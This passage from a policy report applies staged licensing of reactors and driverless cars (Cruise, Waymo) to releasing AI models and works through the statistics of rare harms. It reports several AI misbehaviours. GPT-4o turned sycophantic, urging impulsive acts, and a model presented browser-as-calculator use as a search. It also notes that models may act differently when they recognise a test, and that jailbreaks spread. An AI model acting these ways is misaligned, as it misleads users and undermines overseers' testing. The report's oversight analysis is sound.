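The NRC's guide also tells companies to sequence their tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. In Kestrel's first stage, customer vetting limits misuse while the classifiers get their first long trial. By the time vetting ends and the model opens to the public, the classifiers have a track record. Anthropic released Fable 5 directly to the public in June, with classifiers that only testers had attacked.

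### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can calculate how a reactor's heat and fission products will change when it goes from 5% to 25% power, but no known law links an AI model's exposure to its hazard. A thousand times as many users may mean about a thousand times as much harm from bad medical advice, but the number of users hardly matters if someone steals a copy of the weights. A jailbreak can spread faster than the number of users grows, because one person can find it and post it for everyone. The worked example assumes, as a reactor engineer might, that harm is proportional to exposure, which is reasonable for bad medical advice but not for stolen weights or jailbreaks.

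Regulators could use experience to partly make up for the missing law. If developers recorded the same measurements at each stage for every new model, after ten or so releases a regulator could see how well the results at 300 customers had predicted the results at 3,000. But past models would be a weaker guide to the next one than Vogtle 3 was to Vogtle 4, its near copy, because the next AI model will not be a copy of the last. How much a small release can reveal, even in principle, is a statistical question. Driverless cars, which regulators have also admitted to the roads in stages, are a more direct test of whether early stages predict later ones.

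The more serious problem is that an AI model's most dangerous ability may be present on the first day. A new reactor at 5% power has little radioactive material to release, but limiting a new model to 300 users removes nothing it learned in training. In this respect the model resembles the Chernobyl reactor on the night of the accident, which was running at low power with a full core. Having few users also does not give more time to respond. The NRC could count on ten hours, but a model can write a working attack in minutes, however many users it has.

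Switching off a model's attack functions, or having a weaker model answer dangerous questions, reduces what is available to every user and so lowers the hazard, as long as the safeguard holds. These measures are more like limits on a reactor's power than a cap on the number of users is, so for the most serious risks a regulator should stage the release by ability first and by audience second.

The NRC treats some dangers as independent of a reactor's power. A plant must meet the same security requirements, including defences against sabotage, for a low-power licence as for a full-power one. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a similar danger, so protection against it should be complete before the first outside user gets access.

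The timing of the NRC's one formal finding also matters. The NRC makes it before fuel loading, the last point at which the plant cannot cause a nuclear accident. The equivalent point for an AI model is before the first small group gets access, not before the public launch. The executive order of June 2026 has many gaps, but it correctly gives the government its 30 days of access before the model is released to trusted partners.

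## What happened when driverless cars were licensed in stages?

Much of a driverless car's software, like an AI model, has learned from examples, so nobody can calculate what the car will do next the way engineers mostly can for a reactor at its next power level. California has let driverless cars onto its roads in stages since 2014. On the same day in August 2023, the state allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits 75 days later, while Waymo has kept expanding.

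### The ladder of permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use the roads. It updated its rules in April 2026, as described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now take these steps:

| DMV permit | Who is in the car | Main evidence required first |
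|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver who can take over | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe |
| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles with a test driver; records of failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Deployment | Members of the public | 50,000 miles of driverless testing; a safety case that outside experts may review |

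Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. Before deployment, the DMV must also be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term.

In California, a company that tests with a driver may use any public road, but permits for driverless testing and deployment cover only particular areas, road types, speeds, hours and weather. A deployment permit has no end date, but under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs approval to enter a new area, change its hours, add a car model or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, usually after another 25,000 test miles. New driving software is not on that list, so a company can change how the car drives without new approval if it stays within the permitted conditions. An AI regulator could not copy this, because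 a software change may make a model dangerous.

Companies that carry passengers need separate permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which first allows free rides and later paid ones. They must send the CPUC quarterly reports and, if the cars have no driver, a passenger safety plan. In June 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise its first permit to charge for driverless rides. The permit covered 30 cars on selected streets, at up to 30 mph, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and excluded heavy rain and fog.

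### Cruise expands

By August 2023, Cruise was running 300 cars at night and 100 by day in San Francisco, and Waymo had 250, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Both companies could already offer free driverless rides across the city at any hour. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3 to 1 to let them charge for those rides. The vote gave them a reason to add cars, but neither would say how many it would add. In the CPUC (2023) announcement, Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), San Francisco had asked for safety requirements before any expansion and tried to get the decision put on hold.

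Tech Brew (2023) reports that within days of the vote, one Cruise car drove into wet concrete and several stalled as crowds left a music festival. Cruise blamed the festival for overloading the wireless network its cars relied on. A week after the vote, a fire truck on an emergency call hit a Cruise car and injured its passenger, and another Cruise car crashed the same night. The DMV promptly asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night during an investigation. The DMV also warned that it could suspend or revoke the permits, according to Mission Local (2023).

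### The crash and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her too. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, after which the car was meant to pull over instead of staying where it was. The car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise adds that a mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

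Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next morning. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. They planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it.

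The internet connection was poor during the meetings with the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials did not ask about it. That afternoon, the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and asked about the dragging.

The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, and it did not interview the regulators. It found no proof that Cruise employees intended to mislead anyone, though there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had missed the dragging. NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV got it only on October 13, after hearing about the dragging from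 another agency.

### The suspension and its cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, with immediate effect. It cited the car's behaviour after the impact and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The DMV set no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. Because the CPUC requires a valid DMV permit, the suspension also ended Cruise's driverless passenger service in California.

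Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless taxis in every other market, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise pausing driverless taxi operations in all markets* (2023). Cruise recalled its software, its chief executive left, and it cut about a quarter of its staff.

Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than the fines did. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in California and had offered $75,000. In 2024 it settled with the CPUC for $112,500 and agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report. Cruise had still not resumed driverless rides for the public when GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, so the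 suspension was probably not the only reason it closed.

### Which conditions caught the problem?

A crash like Cruise's would almost certainly not have happened during testing. The company described it as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such a crash happens once in five million miles, 50,000 test miles have about a 1% chance of including one.

The limits on hours did not help either. The crash happened half an hour before the hours in Cruise's first paid permit began, but Cruise could already give free rides at any time even before the August vote. Halving the fleet presumably lowered the chance of a crash on any given night, but every remaining car had the same fault.

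Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA after one, ten and 30 days. The first two reports left out the dragging. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing them, with little supervision from its lawyers.

Cruise's incomplete account to the DMV came to light because the car had recorded what happened and several agencies were asking about it. The DMV could check the account with agencies that knew more, although no permit condition required the agencies to compare information. An AI regulator could plan for such checks by having developers send incident reports and the underlying records to more than one body.

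California's rules require cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but they still don't cover the seconds afterwards, which provided the most important evidence against Cruise. The 2026 rules partly make up for this by letting the DMV demand video and other records of an incident, and companies have less time to respond if there may be an imminent hazard. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

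### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, received a permit for driverless testing in 2018. It began charging for rides with a safety driver in 2022 and for driverless rides after the August 2023 vote. In March 2024 the CPUC let it extend the paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, and in November 2025 the DMV approved much larger areas of northern and southern California. By then Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, four times as many as in August 2023.

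The best-known study of Waymo's safety is by the company's own researchers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same areas. They left out motorways and adjusted for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles to September 2025, show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

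The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers.

Waymo has an interest in these results, and no fully independent study of similar size confirms them. But companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's count, and small errors in the human baseline could not explain differences this large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because about one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the US, so even 127 million miles are too few for a reliable comparison.

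Most of this evidence could come only from public service, an example of what Fisher and Hanemann called dependent learning. All the companies testing in California together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

A good crash record does not rule out failures that appear only at scale. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle a dark junction, but they sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Cruise's festival breakdown in 2023 had a similar cause, since many cars depended on one overloaded system. A test with a few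 cars would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

Cruise and Waymo received the same permission at the same meeting, so the staged permits did not identify the safer company. The regulators learned how the two differed in safety only afterwards, when they could still act on it.

### Could a regulator suspend an AI model as quickly?

The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. It took 11 days to get the full video and another 11 to decide what to do.

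Once the DMV had decided, stopping the service was easy. Cruise controlled its cars, and the police could impound any driverless test car that stayed on the road. Cruise had at most 150 driverless cars out at once, and their passengers could take a bus, a taxi or a Waymo instead. The DMV's rules already let it suspend a permit immediately, so it did not have to stretch a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department arguably did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

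The developer of a closed AI model can switch it off even faster than Cruise could recall its cars. But far more people may depend on the model, and businesses may have built it into their own products. The US government has no clear statutory power to suspend a model on safety grounds. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, there may be no crash scene, injured pedestrian or fire crew to alert the authorities, and the developer may hold the only records.

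Cruise was at a disadvantage in a dispute partly because it was small. Officials might hesitate to suspend Waymo today because that would disrupt many more people. The 2026 rules let the DMV impose restrictions short of suspension without the company's agreement, whereas in August 2023 it asked Cruise to cut its fleet. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a person in the car again. If the hazard is imminent, the restriction applies at once and the company can get a hearing within 21 days. By comparison, the maker of the drug Makena waited two years for its hearing, and the drug stayed on sale throughout.

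Local emergency officials now have a still narrower power to order driverless cars to avoid an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes. The officials don't have to decide whether the cars are safe in general. An AI licence could similarly let a cybersecurity agency have one type of request blocked during an attack, while the model stayed available for other requests.

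## What can a limited release reveal, and what would it miss?

The 50,000 test miles that California requires had about a 1% chance of including a crash like Cruise's. A small release of an AI model is similarly unlikely to reveal a rare harm. The chance depends on how often the harm happens, how much people use the model and how likely anyone is to notice.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If a harm occurs with probability p each time someone uses a model, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. That chance is below 5% if p is above 3/n, so when no harm has been seen, statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial patient had, including in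 subgroups. If 10,000 people use a chatbot for a week without a crisis, the upper bound is one case per 3,333 users. If 500 of them are teenagers, the upper bound for teenagers is one in 167.

Confirming that a harm is very rare can take an impractical amount of use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average US driver.

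Somebody also has to notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before concluding anything from a count of zero. If d is the chance that someone notices a case and connects it to the model, the chance of detecting at least one case is

1 − e<sup>−npd</sup>

The table gives results for a single week for a hypothetical harm that occurs once per 10 million user-weeks. A user-week is one person using the model for one week.

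| Users | Expected cases | Chance of detection if people notice every case | Chance if they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 12 million | 1.2 | 70% | 11% |
| 1.2 billion | 120 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A week-long trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly find no cases. But the upper bound from that result would still be 360,000 cases a week among 1.2 billion users, 3,000 times the true number of 120.

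In the formula, doubling d helps exactly as much as doubling n. But adding users also adds harm, so a regulator should usually ask for better monitoring first. In a very small trial, even perfect monitoring is unlikely to be enough. With 10,000 users, it has only a 0.1% chance of finding this harm in a week.

### From one stage to the next

A regulator can widen access to a model without first showing that it will be safe forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights in service. The test flights can't support a claim about all the flights in service, but together with the engineering evidence they can support a claim about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those six months are safe, they support a claim about the next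 six, when the fleet is larger.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how large the next step can be. They start with the probability, judged before any use, that the system has no dangerous fault, and assume the worst about everything else. The table shows how high that probability must be for a clean record to give 95% confidence that the next stage will also be clean.

| Size of the next stage, compared with all use so far | Confidence needed beforehand |
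|---|---|
| 4% as much | 7% |
| 20% as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

In the bottom row, a clean first stage adds almost nothing to the confidence the regulator needed beforehand. If a developer wants to go from 10,000 users to 12 million, 1,200 times as many, nearly all of the regulator's confidence must come from laboratory tests. A regulator that started with 7% confidence could use a clean record to justify a next stage only 4% as large as all use so far.

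Gradual growth leaves more time to react. In one example, a company runs five driverless vehicles at a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. When the expansion begins, the period for which 95% confidence holds drops to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month during the first year of expansion, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

These results hold only if the system and its use stay the same, but AI developers often update their models. A single accident also destroys the confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work on driverless cars that counts safe use before an upgrade as evidence if there is good reason to think the upgrade made the system safer. It is also hard to believe that a general-purpose model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues allow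 a very low failure rate instead of zero, but then the calculation works only for short periods unless other evidence keeps improving.

### Why staged access reveals less than the formula suggests

The formula treats early users as a fair sample of later ones, but staged access usually begins with people the developer trusts, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. If vetted users are 100 times less likely than the public to misuse a model, 10,000 of them reveal as much about misuse as 100 members of the public would. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. According to *Semiparametric Panel Count Model*, trials before approval have little power to find every side effect, partly because researchers select the patients and treat them in special settings. Vetting an AI model's users removes the people whose behaviour worries the regulator. Trusted users can still reveal honest mistakes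 and show whether safeguards block legitimate work.

Harms also come in clusters, because one person can find a jailbreak and share it. Suppose the harm in the example comes in groups of ten. The release to 12 million users would still produce an average of 1.2 cases a week, but only 0.12 groups, so the chance of seeing any cases in a given week falls from 70% to 11%.

Persistent attackers cause a related problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must get through four steps to complete a dangerous task. Testers try each step ten times, and the agent fails all 40 attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the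 same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

How fast the risk grows with more attempts depends on whether failures erase progress. If each of four steps succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp<sup>4</sup> when failures erase all progress and (Bp)<sup>4</sup>/24 when they erase none. Ten times as many attempts then means about ten times the risk in the first case and 10,000 times the risk in the second, as long as the risk remains small. A release that limits each user to a few attempts could therefore look very safe and reveal little about what happens without the limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that an attempt is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

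Some harms barely exist in a small release. For example, if a harm requires two people's AI agents to meet and mislead each other, the opportunities for it grow with the number of pairs of users. Going from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion, a factor of 120,000, multiplies the number of pairs by about 14 billion.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a closely watched trial may not continue after a general release.

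### An update that passed its user test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had done well in a small trial with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. The full rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

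More users in the trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often like being flattered. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In the formula, n may have been large enough, but d was close to zero because nobody was measuring the harm.

OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems of this kind even when its measurements are favorable. It also planned an extra "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers try the model and give feedback. Volunteers are not typical users either, but they can describe problems the company did not think to measure.

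### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A regulator can look for precursors, events that come before a harm and happen more often. If people bypass a model's safeguards 1,000 times for every serious harm, a trial with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of at least one bypass in its first week and a 0.1% chance of a serious harm. But a precursor is a surrogate endpoint and can mislead as other surrogate endpoints do. A developer could halve the number of bypasses by stopping amateurs without reducing the danger from skilled attackers.

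In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of a model answering a question dangerously can serve as a precursor to rare failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse the same question 99 times and answer it dangerously on the hundredth. The researchers measured this probability for each question in a small set, then used the ten highest values to extrapolate to larger sets. If q is the probability for the riskiest of n questions, then −log(−log q) rises roughly in a straight line with log n.

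Jones and colleagues used 900 test questions to forecast the risk from 90,000. Of their misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Underestimates are the most dangerous errors, and across the main misuse tests their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They suggest tracking the highest probability during a release as a live warning.

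That improves on counting zeros, but it assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and attackers change their questions when earlier ones fail. The experiments also extended the trend at most about a thousandfold, but going from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion is a 120,000-fold increase.

Asking each question many times is useful even without a forecast. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. It found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in their expected number of failures at scale. The size of the difference depended partly on what counted as a failure, so an approval needs to define failure.

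OpenAI has developed a way to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use before anyone has access to it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They then counted how often the new model misbehaved. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team committed to its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

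In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the real rate had changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst was off by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would behave like its predecessor. The simulation was useful mainly where behaviour had changed, and a regulator would care most about those cases.

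The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million (the chance is about 10% by the detection formula). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

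A regulator could require such a simulation before the first stage, so that the limited release can be used mainly to study new uses and determined attackers. Outsiders rarely have the private conversations needed to check the results. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats instead, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which still seems good enough for a rough check.

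### Choosing who goes first

Research on staged AI release has mostly focused on who should get access and how. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier proposals by Solaiman, Shevlane and Seger. Solaiman describes a range from fully closed to fully open models, Shevlane proposes controlled interfaces that let developers monitor users and revoke access, and Seger and colleagues recommend staged or gated release for the most capable models. All three leave the decision to the developer. *MAIAM* would have regulators run the tiers and divide them by purpose, such as learning, exploration and frontier work.

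*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclose their release stages. Google, for example, may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outside testers, and then to a small share of its users, such as subscribers to its most expensive plan. Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from an early failure, but employees and paying subscribers are a poor sample of the public.

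Developers can make up for the shortage of attackers in a limited release by hiring some. Suppose one person in 100,000 would seriously try to misuse the model. A random group of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. If the developer adds 100 hired attackers, the group will have about as many people trying to misuse the model as a release to 10 million would.

Hiring testers to attack the model also lets the developer measure d, which is otherwise a guess. If the developer's monitoring staff don't know who the testers are and catch 20 of their 100 successful bypasses, d is about 20%, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 29%. The upper bound from a clean record then rises from 3/n to 15/n. The developer should count the testers' attempts separately, because including them would make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. Hired testers can still miss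 weaknesses that outsiders find, as the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch suggests.

Random selection helps with a different problem. If account thefts rise by 20% in the month of a release, the model may be responsible, or criminals may simply have had a good month. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could choose by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, treat the phased releases common in the technology industry as a series of such experiments. (Controlled studies of misuse apply the same principle with recruited participants.)

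A lottery among vetted applicants shows the model's effect only on vetted applicants. It works best for measuring harms to the users themselves, such as bad advice or dependence. Li and colleagues assume that one person's access does not affect anyone else's outcomes, which is false when a user attacks a stranger. To measure harms to others, a regulator could randomise access by whole regions or industries, but it would need many of them to detect a rare effect.

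### When to stop and when to move on

Before the release begins, Li and colleagues set a budget for the total harm and a tolerance for the chance of exceeding it. After each stage, their algorithm updates its estimate of the harm and selects the largest next group that keeps the risk within the tolerance. If the budget is gone, nobody new gets access. With an overall tolerance of 5% and five equally cautious stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 1%. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses a similar rule, and its example is a limit on how many users a company may lose because of a faulty update. At most half of the users get the new version during the experiment, and the rest remain available for comparison.

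Budgets suit harms that a regulator can add up, such as fraud losses. For attacks on hospitals, the acceptable number is zero, and a pause after the first attack would come too late, so the rule has to rely on precursors. For Kestrel, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, the approval could require a pause if users bypass the safeguards more than 30 times in a million requests. If the developer's forecast of 20 is right and bypasses are independent, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 1% of million-request periods. Because bypasses tend to come in clusters, false alarms would be more common than that, and the regulator might want to count distinct bypass methods instead.

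If the regulator did not fix the rule in advance, a developer could end the stage after any week without a case and present that week as evidence of safety. In the release to 12 million users, a week has a 30% chance of passing without a case, even if people notice every case that occurs. The developer would therefore have a 76% chance of getting at least one such week within four weeks.

The same reasoning gives a minimum length for each stage. To have a 95% chance of detecting a harm, a stage with N users needs to last

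3 / (N p d) weeks

For the harm in the example, a stage with 12 million users would need to last two and a half weeks if people notice every case, and 25 weeks if they notice one in ten. With 10,000 users, it would need to last more than 57 years even if people notice every case. A regulator should therefore state the rate of harm that each stage is meant to rule out, and should not claim that a small stage can rule out everything. It should also allow for delays in discovering harm. If fraud takes two months to come to light, the last two months of a stage provide little evidence about it.

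*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) proposes requiring a minimum amount of evidence before any decision on software that has learned to land a craft. It bases approval on the probability that the true success rate is high enough, because a high observed rate can be luck. Suppose the software must succeed 90% of the time and lands safely in 19 of 20 tests. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the probability that the true rate exceeds 90% is only about 64%.

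AI companies have worked to much shorter schedules. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the outside evaluator METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks, and that SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and had about 20 customers. Even if each customer had 1,000 people using the model, a preview in which no harm was seen would have ruled out only harms more common than about one per 12,000 user-weeks.

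The length of the stage matters most when the next step is irreversible. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model through its own service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm in the example during those 11 days, Moonshot would have needed about 19 million users and perfect monitoring. It could have withdrawn the model if a problem had appeared in the first week, but by the third week the weights were already public.

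## What would a confirmatory study of an AI model look like?

Like the makers of many cancer drugs, AI developers rely on early measures known as surrogate endpoints. Benchmark scores and red-team reports stand in for the outcome that matters, which is harm to people, such as stolen savings, a hospital locked out of its computers or an epidemic. None of the published US terms of 2026 required a follow-up study, so a regulator that wanted one would have to design it.

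Surrogates have already misled users of simpler AI products. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. It did well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of cases and wrongly raised alarms for 18% of patients.

Models also now score too high on benchmarks of dangerous knowledge for the results to reassure anyone. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative. A low score used to suggest that a model could not help an attacker much, but evaluators cannot tell from a high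 one whether an untrained person could do anything with the answers.

### How medicine tests a surrogate

Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer only because they were healthier to begin with. To test a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage, researchers therefore compare whole trials. They plot each past drug's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival. If the points lie close to a line, they can use a new drug's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on survival. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the survival effects that the surrogate effects account for.

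Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this method to AI products. A company changes a chatbot, scores the new version on test questions and wants to know whether real users will be better off. It needs data from more than one past change, because a single change cannot show how much the results vary between changes. The past changes must also resemble the new one.

Measurement error makes a surrogate look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a customer support chatbot, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24 in the company's records. But even with an R² of 0.6, a company that accepts a 5% risk of releasing a useless or harmful change could, by his formula, release only about 7% of its changes on test scores alone. When he tried the method on 183 real experiments from the website Upworthy, the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome was so weak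 that every change needed a live test.

A regulator could collect such data points for everyday harms like fraud, since each new model brings a change in test scores and perhaps a change in reported incidents. For biological weapons there are no outcomes to plot, and better test questions can't replace the missing data. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that in medicine, too, some assumptions need outcome data however good the benchmark is.

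Researchers can still study things closer to the outcome, such as the plans people write with a model's help or what people manage to do in a laboratory. Inferring the risk of an attack from laboratory results remains a matter of judgment.

### A trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a confirmatory study in biology is a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

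The participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The first group could choose among the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

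The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

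Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

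The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the main result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

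| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

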